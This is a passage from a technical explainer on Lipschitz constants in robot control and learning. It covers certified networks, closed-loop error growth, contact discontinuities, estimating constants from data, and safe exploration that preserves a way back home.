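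In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that ordinary training methods work on these layers unchanged. The layers need extra computation mainly during training, because the program has to recompute W at every step. After training, many of them can store the final weights and run as fast as ordinary layers.

Brau and colleagues also note that attention layers, the core of the transformer networks behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by one another, so it gets steeper as they grow, like the squaring function. It does have a finite constant on any bounded region, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of the older image networks.

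Policies that pick from a list of actions need a different guarantee because they jump from one action to another. The scores they use to choose can still be Lipschitz. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L and the highest exceeds the second highest by m, no input change smaller than m/(L√2) alters the choice. For example, if m = 3 and L = 10, the choice is stable for any input change smaller than about 0.21. This does not show that the choice is correct.

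Gradient penalties are the easiest method to add to existing training, and they certify nothing. *DAMP* (2026), a recent method for humanoid walking, adds to the training loss the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a | s)‖²

over states s and actions a from the robot's own runs, where π(a | s) is the probability density of action a in state s. Suppose the policy plans a single action μ(s) and adds normally distributed noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. Averaged over the noise, the penalty is then μ′(s)²/σ², so training favours a flatter policy. (If training can also adjust σ, more noise lowers the penalty too.) Because the average covers only states that the robot visited, the policy can be arbitrarily steep elsewhere. It can even be steep at a few visited states if it is flat at the others.

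### From the network to the closed loop

A bound on the policy covers one action, but each action affects the next state. Consider two runs that start from slightly different states. If the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant ℓₓ for changes in the state and ℓᵤ for changes in the action, the difference Δx between the runs satisfies

‖Δxₖ₊₁‖ ≤ (ℓₓ + ℓᵤ L_π) ‖Δxₖ‖

With ℓₓ = 1, ℓᵤ = 0.02 and L_π = 12, the difference can grow by a factor of 1.24 per step. After 50 steps, which is one second for a controller that acts 50 times per second, the factor is 1.24⁵⁰, or about 47,000, so an initial difference of 1 millimetre could become 47 metres. With L_π = 2, the factor is at most 1.04 per step, or about 7 after 50 steps.

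The looseness of the network bound therefore matters a great deal. If multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 12 but the network's true constant is 6, the factor after 50 steps is at most 289.

Even with exact constants, this calculation can be far too pessimistic. It adds the policy's effect to the drift of the dynamics, although a controller is meant to counteract that drift. For example, suppose a robot with one coordinate moves according to xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.02uₖ. The policy u = 12x pushes the robot away from the target, and differences grow by a factor of 1.24 per step. The policy u = −12x has the same Lipschitz constant but pushes the robot back, so differences shrink by a factor of 0.76 per step and about a millionth remains after 50 steps. Ranking stabilising policies by their Lipschitz constants would favour the gentler policy u = −2x, even though it corrects errors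 more slowly and leaves 13 percent after 50 steps.

A stability argument restores the missing information about direction. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, study a policy that imitates an expert controller. They assume conditions under which the expert brings the robot back to its target, and treat the imitation as a small disturbance of the expert. If the learned policy differs from the expert by at most ε in any state, and sensor errors have size at most ζ, the robot's action differs from the expert's by at most L_π ζ + ε. This displaces the next state by at most ℓᵤ(L_π ζ + ε). If the expert's closed loop multiplies differences by at most ρ < 1 per step, earlier displacements fade while new ones arrive, and the distance from the expert's path never exceeds

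ℓᵤ(L_π ζ + ε) / (1 − ρ)

Suppose the expert is u = −12x, which gives ρ = 0.76, and the learned policy has L_π = 12, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.01. The robot then stays within 0.02 × 0.22 / 0.24 ≈ 0.018 of the expert's path for as long as it runs. This bound no longer contains the factor of 47,000, although the network is no smoother than before.

The theorem also requires the robot to stay in the region where the expert gave demonstrations, because ε doesn't cover other states. Inside that region, the learned policy's Lipschitz constant, L_π, helps to bound ε. If every state there is within a distance d of a demonstrated one, the learned policy's output differs between the two states by at most L_π d, and the expert's by at most L* d, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. So ε is at most the error on the demonstrations plus (L_π + L*)d. The same argument extends a safety test to nearby settings.

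A low limit on L_π reduces the effect of sensor errors on this bound, but it can also raise the bound by keeping the policy from copying the expert. A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 2, for example, cannot copy an expert with a constant of 12. If x runs from −1 to 1, the gap between their actions reaches 10 at the edges and the distance bound rises from 0.018 to 0.84.

Al Makdah and colleagues show the trade-off between performance and robustness to sensor errors in a simulated vehicle that follows a set path. The expert policy had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A learned policy whose constant was limited to 1 copied the expert exactly, but one limited to 0.1 tracked the path poorly even with perfect sensors. When the researchers added sensor errors of size up to 0.5, the first policy's performance got worse, while the second's hardly changed. The second policy is not necessarily preferable,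 since a policy can be insensitive to errors because it responds weakly to all inputs.

### A pendulum and a video game

Tasks differ in how much smoothness they allow. The best policy for swinging a pendulum upright switches abruptly between opposite torques, so any limit on the policy's Lipschitz constant rules it out. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained ordinary networks and Sandwich networks of similar size on this task in simulation, with ten random starts for each combination of network type and limit.

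Without disturbances, a Sandwich network with a limit of 4 scored −157, almost as well as the ordinary network's −153, where 0 would be perfect. When Barbara and colleagues delayed the sensor readings by a tenth of a second, the Sandwich policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the ordinary policy could not. A small attack on the sensor readings also defeated the ordinary policy, while the Sandwich policy withstood it with only slight oscillations. Lowering the limit to 3, however, hurt performance.

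They also compared types of layer on the video game Pong, where the policy sees the screen and moves a paddle. Scores run from −21 to 21. For each policy, they measured how large a disturbance of the image had to be before the policy lost on average. These are some of their results:

| Network | Allowed constant | Largest ratio found | Undisturbed score | Random noise needed | Targeted attack needed |
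|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.16 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 60 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 58.1 |

With a Lipschitz limit of 10, spectral normalisation produced a policy that lost nearly every point. The Sandwich policy with the same limit scored almost as well as the ordinary network, and an attack had to be more than ten times as large to beat it. The Cayley network came closer to its allowed constant than the Sandwich network but scored lower and was easier to beat, so a tight bound alone does not explain the Sandwich network's results. Barbara and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater freedom of the Sandwich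 layers.

Barbara and colleagues used training settings chosen for the ordinary networks throughout, which if anything put the bounded networks at a disadvantage. But they designed their attacks on Pong to cause the largest change in the policy's output, not the largest loss of points, so a better attack might succeed with a smaller disturbance. They leave open whether the benefits carry over to real robots.

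### Cloned policies with bad sensors

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions without trying them out. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, add a limit on the constant and derive a certificate for the total reward. Sensor errors of size up to ζ can lower it by at most C L_π ζ, where

C = (1/(1 − γ)) (Lᵣ + γ R L_P/(1 − γ))

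Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and R is the largest reward in one step. Lᵣ and L_P limit how fast the reward and the next-state probabilities can change, respectively.

This certificate can be weak even for plausible values. If γ = 0.99 and R, Lᵣ and L_P all equal 1, then C is 10,000. For a policy with L_π = 5 and sensor errors of 0.03, the certificate allows a loss of up to 1,500 points. But no policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ) = 100 points under these conditions, so the certificate doesn't rule out any possible loss.

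The condition on L_P also causes a problem when the next state follows from the present one without any randomness. Wu and colleagues measure changes in the next state by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Without randomness, two slightly different next states are already at the maximum distance of 1, so no finite L_P exists. The simulated walking robots in their experiments move this way, so the certificate does not cover them. The experiments test whether smoothness helps in practice.

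Their method rescales every layer to a size that training can adjust, and penalises the product of these sizes when it exceeds the target. Training may miss the target, but the product is still a valid bound on how sharply the finished network can react. Wu and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts from 100 recorded runs per task, with four training runs for each method. They then trained a second network to disturb the sensor readings as harmfully as possible.

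On a simulated humanoid, disturbances of up to 0.03 reduced the average reward of ordinary cloning from 5,399 to 2,348. With a limit of 5, the reward fell from 5,313 to 3,548. On a two-legged walker, the policy kept 2,268 points with the limit and 1,394 without it. On a one-legged hopper, the limit raised the result only from 889 to 1,094. Random errors of the same size hardly affected the humanoid or the walker under either method, so for those two the benefit appears mainly against deliberate or unlucky errors.

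Individual runs varied widely. For the walker under attack, the standard deviation was 1,689 points with the limit and 1,551 without it, so many runs of the smoother policy still scored poorly. Wu and colleagues also found that setting the limit too low reduced performance when there were no disturbances, and setting it too high had little effect.

### Humanoid robots

Policies trained in simplified simulations often make real robots shake. In 2024, Chen, He and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-constrained policies, which use a gradient penalty to smooth a humanoid's movements. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) extends the idea to control how stiffly a robot responds when pushed.

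Their policy gives each joint a target position 50 times per second, and a simple motor controller with stiffness K_p pulls the joint towards it. When a push moves the joint, the policy senses this and also moves the target. The stiffness that the push meets is therefore

K = K_p(1 − cJ)

for a single joint, where J is the slope of the policy's output with respect to the joint's position and c is a scaling factor, 0.25 in their set-up. If K_p = 100 and J = 2, the stiffness is 50. If J = −2, it is 150. A limit of 2 on the size of J allows both, and lowering the limit only brings the stiffness closer to K_p. The sign of the slope matters here, as it does in the closed loop. He and Nakamura therefore penalise excess stiffness directly, with a separate limit for each direction, and call the method SILC.

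SILC is still a penalty, so it does not guarantee that a robot's stiffness stays within the set limit. In one test, a simulated robot's hand was pulled down with a force of 40 newtons. The measured stiffness was about 1,000 newtons per metre when the limit was 1,000, but about 400 when the limit was 200. The calculated stiffness did stay within its limit in all the directions sampled during a stepping motion, but that calculation includes only the response to joint positions.

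For walking, they compared SILC with a single limit of 2 on the policy's slope and with a baseline that had no limit. They could not reduce the single limit much below 2, because the robot became unstable. The averages come from 1,024 simulated robots with random speed commands:

| Training | Action jitter (×10⁴) | Joint-velocity jitter (×10⁵) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.13 ± 1.94 | 1.68 ± 0.51 | 7.58 ± 10.74 |
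| Single limit | 3.52 ± 7.00 | 1.74 ± 1.96 | 5.09 ± 4.76 |
| SILC, soft setting | 3.19 ± 0.28 | 2.03 ± 0.28 | 4.99 ± 5.17 |
| SILC, stiff setting | 3.08 ± 0.19 | 1.97 ± 0.17 | 4.77 ± 3.07 |

Both kinds of limit made the commands smoother and reduced average energy use, but the joints moved less smoothly. The spreads are large, especially for energy. According to the paper's text, SILC uses more energy than the single limit, but the paper's figures show slightly less. The baseline is also weak, because He and Nakamura removed its penalty on jittery actions and cut its other smoothness terms to a tenth.

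They then tested the policies on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. When they tied a 2.5-kilogram weight to its right hand and dropped the weight, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds under SILC and 2.4 seconds under the baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, SILC roughly halved the typical rotation speed of its body, from 0.472 to 0.247, and reduced horizontal accelerations by about a fifth. These results are encouraging, but He and Nakamura do not report their spread and compare SILC only with the baseline. The hardware tests therefore do not show whether the separate stiffness limits work better than the simpler penalty from 2024.

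## When does the Lipschitz assumption fail on a physical robot?

The certificates described so far require a Lipschitz constant that is finite and known. Both conditions may be realistic for a drone in open air. But a robot that walks or handles objects repeatedly makes and breaks contact, and there may be no finite constant at a contact. Even where one exists, measurements alone cannot guarantee that the engineer's estimate is high enough.

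### Impacts and friction

Suppose a walking robot swings its foot towards a kerb at 1 metre per second, and both foot and kerb are perfectly rigid. The foot stops if the toe is 0.05 millimetres below the top of the kerb, but carries on at 1 metre per second if the toe is 0.05 millimetres above it. The starting heights differ by 0.0001 metres and the resulting speeds by 1 metre per second, a ratio of 10,000. Halving the height difference doubles the ratio, so no Lipschitz constant is large enough to bound it. The Lyapunov check on a grid then fails, because no grid is fine enough to ensure that neighbouring states behave alike.

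A foot that lands on flat ground also stops abruptly, but the difference between two nearby states soon disappears because the higher foot lands a moment after the lower one. Other contacts separate nearby states permanently. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) describe a block that falls onto one corner. The block topples left or right depending on which side of that corner its centre of mass is on, so two almost identical drops can end in very different positions.

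Dry friction also causes jumps in force. The friction on a sliding box has about the same strength at every speed and always opposes the motion, so it reverses abruptly when the box changes direction. That jump does little harm, since friction slows the box to a stop either way. A slipping grasp is more serious, because an object usually meets less friction once it starts to slide. Suppose a gripper can hold an object against a pull of 5 newtons but resists with only 4 once the object slips. Increasing the pull from 4.99 to 5.01 newtons then raises the net force on the object from zero to about 1 newton, and the object slides out.

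If each of a foot's four corners can be in the air, stick or slide, the foot has 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, which engineers call contact modes. The dynamics can be smooth within every mode but jump when the mode changes. To prevent rare but damaging spikes in force, Zhang and colleagues recommend enforcing force limits, especially near the transitions from free movement to contact and from contact to sliding. They also report that robots that combine a vision-language model with certified safety filters still have trouble when the contact mode changes.

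### Real contact is compliant

However, no real object is perfectly rigid. The ground and the foot both deform a little, so the force builds up over a short distance and the ratio stays finite, though it becomes large enough to cause difficulty.

Take a foot with a mass of 1 kilogram on ground with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, and a controller or simulator that advances in steps of 1 millisecond. If one foot presses 1 millimetre deeper into the ground than another, it meets 100 newtons more force. Over one step, this changes its speed by

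100,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 / 1 = 0.1 metres per second

A difference of 0.001 metres has become a difference of 0.1 metres per second, so the constant is at least 100. In the earlier Lyapunov example, the dynamics had a constant of 1.2 and the Lyapunov function had to fall by 0.046 at every grid point. If the constant were 100 and everything else stayed the same, the function would have to fall by 3.01.

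Part of this number comes from the choice of units. If the engineer measures height in units of 4 millimetres, and the ground acts as a spring without damping, the constant for one step drops to about 1.13. But a grid spacing of 0.01 then means 0.04 millimetres of height, so the grid becomes 250 times finer in that coordinate. The bound still compounds, and over 50 steps (a twentieth of a second here) it allows a difference to grow by a factor of about 500.

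The problem is often hard to see in simulation because simulated contacts are much softer than real ones. Parmar and colleagues worked with MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator whose default stiffness is 2,000 to 2,500 newtons per metre for each kilogram. At 2,500, a simulated cube 10 centimetres wide sank 12 millimetres into the floor on average, whereas a real object's deformation is often invisible to the eye. The foot in the example above is 40 times as stiff as this simulated contact. An engineer who measured a Lipschitz constant in such a simulation could therefore get a value far too low for the real robot.

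Stiff contact also makes the dynamics harder to learn. In a simple test, Parmar and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of two ground stiffnesses to predict the speed of a falling mass after one time step. With the stiffer ground, the average squared error against the true dynamics was about five times as high. They explain that deep learning tends to fit the smoothest function that matches the data, and that techniques such as spectral normalisation encourage this. A low Lipschitz constant can therefore help a policy but harm a model of the robot's dynamics, because a model whose output cannot change abruptly gets impacts wrong.

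### Ways around the jump

One option is to use a different constant in each region. Each constant still covers the worst case within its region, so an engineer could use a low constant in free flight and a high one near the ground. The benefit is much greater for a drone that rarely lands than for a robot that puts a foot down several times a second. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make a function's constant arbitrarily high even if the function is almost flat everywhere else. The paper replaces the worst-case constant with an average one, which is suitable when the goal is low average error but not for a safety proof, because the steep places may be exactly where the robot falls.

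A separate model for each contact mode avoids the large Lipschitz constant as long as the robot stays in that mode, but the controller has to detect when the mode changes. If a foot lands at 1 metre per second and the controller detects the contact 5 milliseconds late, the predicted speed is wrong by the full 1 metre per second during that time. A proof also has to cover every mode the robot might enter next. The exact derivatives of the contact equations do not help here because, as *DiffContact* (2026) explains, they describe only changes within the current mode.

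This lack of information also affects training. A differentiable simulator calculates how a small change in the policy would change the simulated motion, which lets training improve the policy directly. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) lists two obstacles to this. The jumps at contact produce wrong derivatives, and objects that are not touching produce derivatives of zero. Modelling contact as a spring avoids the jumps, but the simulator's errors then grow with the spring's stiffness, the speed of the impact and the length of the time step.

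Smoothing the contact is the usual remedy. Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, use a model that multiplies the contact force by

s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κd))

where d is how deeply the foot has sunk into the ground, and is negative when the foot is above it. The steepest slope of s is κ/4, so the designer chooses the constant by choosing κ. With κ = 1,000 per metre, the slope is at most 250 per metre, but a foot 1 millimetre above the ground already receives 27 percent of the force. With κ = 10,000, it receives less than 0.01 percent, and the slope rises to 2,500.

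To train with stiff contact, Aditya and colleagues simulate several slightly shifted copies of the foot at each impact and average the results. They still need a finite κ, because the derivative is zero on both sides of a true jump, so averaging the derivatives gives zero and misses the jump. Their policies worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. *DiffContact* keeps hard contact in the simulated motion and smooths only the derivatives. With this method, a four-legged robot could trot over debris and slippery ground and withstand pushes after less than two minutes of training on a desktop computer.

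These results are good evidence that a robot can learn to handle contact even though its dynamics are not usefully Lipschitz. However, they do not certify safety, and the researchers use smoothing only to improve training. A bound calculated from a smoothed simulation would apply only to that simulation.

The engineer can also state the assumption over controller settings instead of states, as SafeOpt and LoSBO do. Each setting is then judged by one measurement of a whole run, such as the lowest height reached, which may change gradually with the setting even if the robot touches the ground many times. Whether it does depends on what the engineer measures. Suppose the setting is how high a robot lifts its foot to step over a 10-centimetre kerb. If safety means keeping the robot's body above a certain height, the body's lowest height jumps between a lift of 9.9 centimetres, which trips the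 robot, and one of 10.1. If the safety margin is the gap between foot and kerb, it changes smoothly from −0.1 to 0.1 centimetres. A margin that the robot can measure before contact is therefore more likely to satisfy the assumption.

Finally, the engineer can make the jump smaller. Zhang and colleagues mention slowing the approach, which reduces peak forces. If the robot touches a surface at 0.1 metres per second instead of 1, its speed can drop by only a tenth as much when it stops. Should the engineer know that contact changes the safety margin by at most J, and that no more than one such change separates the tested state from a state at distance d, a measured margin m still guarantees a margin of

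m − L d − J

at the new state. This needs no Lipschitz constant for the jump itself, but it does need a reliable value for J.

### Estimating the constant from data

Even for smooth dynamics, somebody has to choose a value for L. The obvious method is to compare all pairs of measurements and take the steepest slope:

L̂ = max |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Without noise, none of these slopes can exceed the true constant, so the estimate is either correct or too low. In the drone example, a setting of 1.0 gave a margin of 0.6 and a setting of 1.3 gave 0.4. The slope between them is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. An engineer who used this as L would conclude that settings up to 1.9 are safe, but the original constant of 2 guarantees safety only up to 1.5.

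More data will usually raise the estimate of the Lipschitz constant, but cannot show that it is high enough. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that data cannot provide an upper bound on the constant unless the samples include every possible input, because the function may be steepest somewhere outside the samples. Data can provide a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true constant with a chosen probability. Keslin suggests lowering that probability so that the estimate exceeds the true constant more often. But this only allows the estimate to be too high more often, and does not guarantee that it ever will be.

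Noise can make the estimated Lipschitz constant too large. If each reading of the drone's height can be wrong by 0.05 metres, two flights with settings only 0.01 apart can differ by 0.1 metres through error alone, which suggests a slope of 10 even if the true constant is 2. The error in the slope grows as the settings get closer together. In the doctoral thesis *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, Huang (2023) warns that the steepest-slope estimate can become extremely large under noise.

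If the error never exceeds E, the engineer can subtract 2E from each difference before dividing. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) extends this correction to errors in the inputs. The corrected estimate can again be too low but never too high. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses a related rule, taking the smallest constant consistent with the data. This estimate approaches the true constant as data accumulate, but a robot that has to be safe after 20 trials cannot rely on that convergence.

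*Data-Driven Model Invalidation* also gives a finite sample size, N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε and δ both set to 0.01, 461 samples are enough to conclude with 99 percent confidence that the estimated bound fails for less than 1 percent of new data from the same source. The guarantee does not limit how steep the function is where the bound fails.

To estimate the constant itself accurately takes far more data. Huang considers smooth functions on a cube with sides of length M and d coordinates, whose second derivatives never exceed K. Even without noise, a method that estimates the constant of every such function to within ε needs at least

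n ≥ (MK / (20ε))ᵈ

samples. If M = 1, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is 10ᵈ, which is 100 samples for two coordinates, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Halving ε multiplies the minimum by 2ᵈ. With normally distributed noise and randomly placed samples, it multiplies the requirement by more than 2ᵈ⁺⁴, at least once ε is small. For two coordinates, that is a factor of 64 instead of 4.

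*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) explains why random sampling does badly in the worst case. If the function reaches its steepest slope at only one point, the samples must include two points close to it, on opposite sides and lined up with the steepest direction. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) also finds that the constant becomes harder to estimate as the number of coordinates grows. Huang's bound is for the hardest functions in the class, so an ordinary robot may need fewer samples. But the engineer can't tell how many without K, another unknown limit on how abruptly the function can change.

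### Trials that must already be safe

A robot cannot collect these samples freely, because it needs the constant to decide which trials are safe and needs trials to estimate the constant. The engineer can estimate the slopes between 1.0 and 1.3 from the drone's flights in that range, but certifying a setting of 1.5 also requires the slope between 1.3 and 1.5, where the drone has not flown. If the controller starts to oscillate at 1.4, the earlier flights may show no sign of it.

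A safe search avoids unsafe regions, so it misses the data that are likely to be the most important. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) point out in *PACSBO* that unsafe regions may be less smooth than safe ones, for example because the robot becomes unstable there. The data from a safe search can therefore make the whole function look smoother than it is.

PACSBO estimates smoothness during the search, using the RKHS norm that SafeOpt needs rather than the Lipschitz constant, but the difficulty is much the same. The norm calculated from the data approaches the true norm from below, so using it directly would make the search too risky. Tokmak and colleagues therefore train a neural network on artificial functions whose norms they know, and use it to predict the norm of the real function. They then generate random functions that fit the robot's data and raise the prediction if it is too low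 compared with the average norm of these functions.

They prove that the final value is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the random functions are, on average, at least as rough as the real one by this measure. Nobody can check this condition from the safe trials, because the real function may be rougher in regions they did not cover. PACSBO ran successfully on a real Furuta pendulum, which shows that the approach is practical, but the guarantee still depends on a judgement about regions the robot has not visited.

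If two measurements differ by more than the Lipschitz constant L allows, even after subtracting the possible error, the engineer knows that L is too low and can stop. But to justify a value of L, the engineer needs information from outside the trials, such as the physical knowledge or simulation that Fiedler and colleagues suggest. For a robot that makes contact, the simulated surfaces would have to be as stiff as the real ones, and the default settings that Parmar and colleagues examined make them softer.

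### From one task to another

A Lipschitz constant can also describe how quickly the right controller changes when the task changes. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that a safety requirement can make this constant larger. Their theory concerns linear-quadratic control, in which the robot moves according to

xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + D wₖ

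and pays a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu at each step. The matrix Q defines the task by setting the cost of each kind of deviation, and R sets the cost of the robot's actions. For every Q, there is a best controller for random disturbances with an average of zero, K_unsafe(Q). A second controller, K_safe(Q), is best against the worst disturbance of limited total size. Engineers call this requirement H∞ robustness. Under several conditions,

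Lip(K_safe) ≥ [η³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))] × Lip(K_unsafe)

where Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the map from task to controller, and η, between 0 and 1, describes how well the matrices A, B and R line up.

The factor in square brackets can be arbitrarily large, but when it is below 1 the theorem does not show that the safe map is steeper. For a robot with one coordinate and B = R = 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖), which is 1.7 for ‖A‖ = 0.1 and 0.67 for ‖A‖ = 0.25. The theorem does not apply if ‖A‖ is above about 0.26. Where it does apply, the robot loses roughly three quarters or more of any deviation at each step without any control, unlike a humanoid, which falls over if its controller stops. The factor grows as ‖A‖ shrinks because a robot that settles by itself needs little control, so its ordinary controller hardly depends on the task.

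The experiments suggest that the effect is more general than the theorem. In random systems with four coordinates, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe controller, even where the conditions of the theorem did not hold. Slutzky and colleagues also trained networks to imitate safe and unsafe teachers and measured how far the networks' outputs were from the teachers', both on the training tasks and on new ones. In the quadcopter simulation, the task was to fly to a given position:

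| System | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Robust to disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Robust to disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |

The networks copied all the teachers fairly well on the training tasks. On new tasks, the quadcopter's error was about six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the unsafe one. This error is the distance from the teacher's output, so it does not show how often the quadcopter would enter a forbidden zone or lose control. The comparison also covers only imitation learning.

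If the result carries over to real robots, a controller that performs well on new tasks may not transfer its safe behaviour equally well. The distance that one tested task covers is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. If the constant is five times as large, the training tasks have to be a fifth as far apart, which for target positions in three dimensions means 125 times as many tasks.

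The theory does not cover forbidden zones, for which the Lipschitz constant may not even be finite. If an obstacle lies straight ahead, the quadcopter may need to go around the left side to reach a target slightly left of the centre line, and around the right side to reach one slightly right of it. The two targets can be arbitrarily close together and still require the quadcopter to set off in different directions.

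## Can a robot return from what it tries while learning?

A Lipschitz constant can help show that a new state is safe to enter, but not that the robot can leave it. A rover may drive down a gentle slope into a crater without breaking any constraint and then be unable to climb out, which ends its exploration just as a crash would.

### Why exploration guarantees assume a way back

A learning robot has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. R-MAX, a standard exploration algorithm from 2001, encourages this by planning as if every poorly known action earned a bonus equal to the largest reward in the problem, so the robot heads for whatever it knows least about. Proofs that algorithms of this kind explore efficiently assume that the robot can reach every state from every other, because then the robot loses only the time it takes to get back from a bad choice.

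A crashed helicopter is in an absorbing state, from which it cannot reach the states it has not yet seen, so the proof no longer applies. The exploration bonus makes a crash more likely, because an untried steep dive earns the full bonus. Moldovan and Abbeel note that researchers usually present the ergodicity assumption as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in practice. They contrast the algorithms with a novice pilot, who barely lifts the helicopter off the ground, puts it down again, and stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

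### Getting home with a chosen probability

No helicopter can be certain of getting home, because some unlucky sequence of events could always break it. Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety therefore asks only for a chosen probability δ, the safety level. Its formal definition uses the robot's belief, meaning a probability for each version of the dynamics that it considers possible. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy π_r satisfies

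E[Pr(the robot reaches home from s_T, following π_r)] ≥ δ

where s_T is the robot's state when the operator recalls it. The average covers the recall time T, the chance events on the way out and the uncertainty about the dynamics. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that a recall is equally likely at every step, with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999, the robot explores for about 1,000 steps on average.

The safety level means little without this expected duration. Suppose the operator recalls the delivery robot with probability 0.1 after each trip, so it makes ten trips on average. If it always takes the short route, with a 1 percent risk of destruction per trip, the probability that it still works when recalled is about 0.91. If it makes 100 trips on average, that probability falls to about 0.50.

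### Why simpler definitions fail

Safety is a property of policies rather than of individual states and actions, because the risk also depends on how often the robot uses them. Labelling each state and action as safe or unsafe and forbidding the unsafe ones would be easier, but it would ignore this. The delivery robot survives one trip through the crowd with 99 percent probability and 100 trips with 37 percent, so neither label fits the crowd. In Moldovan and Abbeel's own example, the same first action begins one policy that is safe at level 0.8 and another that is certain to end in a dead end.

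The definition of δ-safety requires a single return policy that works across the robot's whole belief about the dynamics. It would be too weak to require only that some way back exists in every version of the dynamics possible under that belief. For example, a basement might have two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit. If the robot has no idea which is which, a way back certainly exists, but any exit it picks has only a 0.5 probability of leading home.

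Averaging the possible models into one is also misleading. Suppose a robot must climb a ramp to get home, and the ramp is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so ten attempts almost certainly get the robot home. In reality, every attempt has the same result as the first, so the robot has a 0.5 probability of never returning. The average model treats the attempts as independent, although they all depend on the same unknown property of the ramp.

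### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Finding δ-safe policies is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT into the problem of getting a robot home. 3SAT asks whether some choice of yes-or-no values satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A or B or not C". One can picture each condition as a room with three doors, each of which opens only if its variable has the right value. The same variable can control doors in many rooms. If the robot considers all combinations of values equally likely, it has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one combination satisfies every condition. An efficient general test for δ-safety would therefore solve 3SAT efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

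Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is easier to check. It uses the average model after all, but adds a penalty for each uncertain step:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

Here P is the true, unknown probability of moving to state s′, and p is its average over the belief. The penalty is zero for a step whose result the robot can predict and negative otherwise. It is cautious because, when P is below p, the calculation subtracts the whole shortfall, as if s′ were certain to lead home, and when P is above p, it adds nothing. The real probability of getting home is therefore at least as high as the penalised one.

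The algorithm then works in two steps. It first finds the return policy with the highest penalised probability v(s) of getting home from each state s, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then looks for the exploration policy that collects the most reward and bonuses while satisfying

E[Σₜ γᵗ((1 − γ) v(sₜ) + γ σ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ δ

The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the first term averages the chance of getting home over all possible recall times. The second term adds the penalties for uncertain steps on the way out. Standard linear programming solves both stages of the calculation. The robot takes one action, updates its belief with what it sees, and plans again.

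Each time it makes a new plan, the algorithm also resets home to the robot's current state. The safety level therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole mission. If 100 successive plans each carried an independent 2 percent risk, the robot would have only a 13 percent chance of being able to retrace its whole route.

A small grid world shows how cautious the penalty is. Each square is equally likely to have any whole-number height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares when it enters a square. If it moves east from its starting square, the way back leads through a square it has not seen. One of that square's five possible heights would block the robot, so the true probability of getting back is 0.8.

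In the average model, an attempt on the uncertain step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. Each of these two outcomes adds −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16 to the penalty, so σ = −0.32. For a robot that keeps trying,

v = −0.32 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2v

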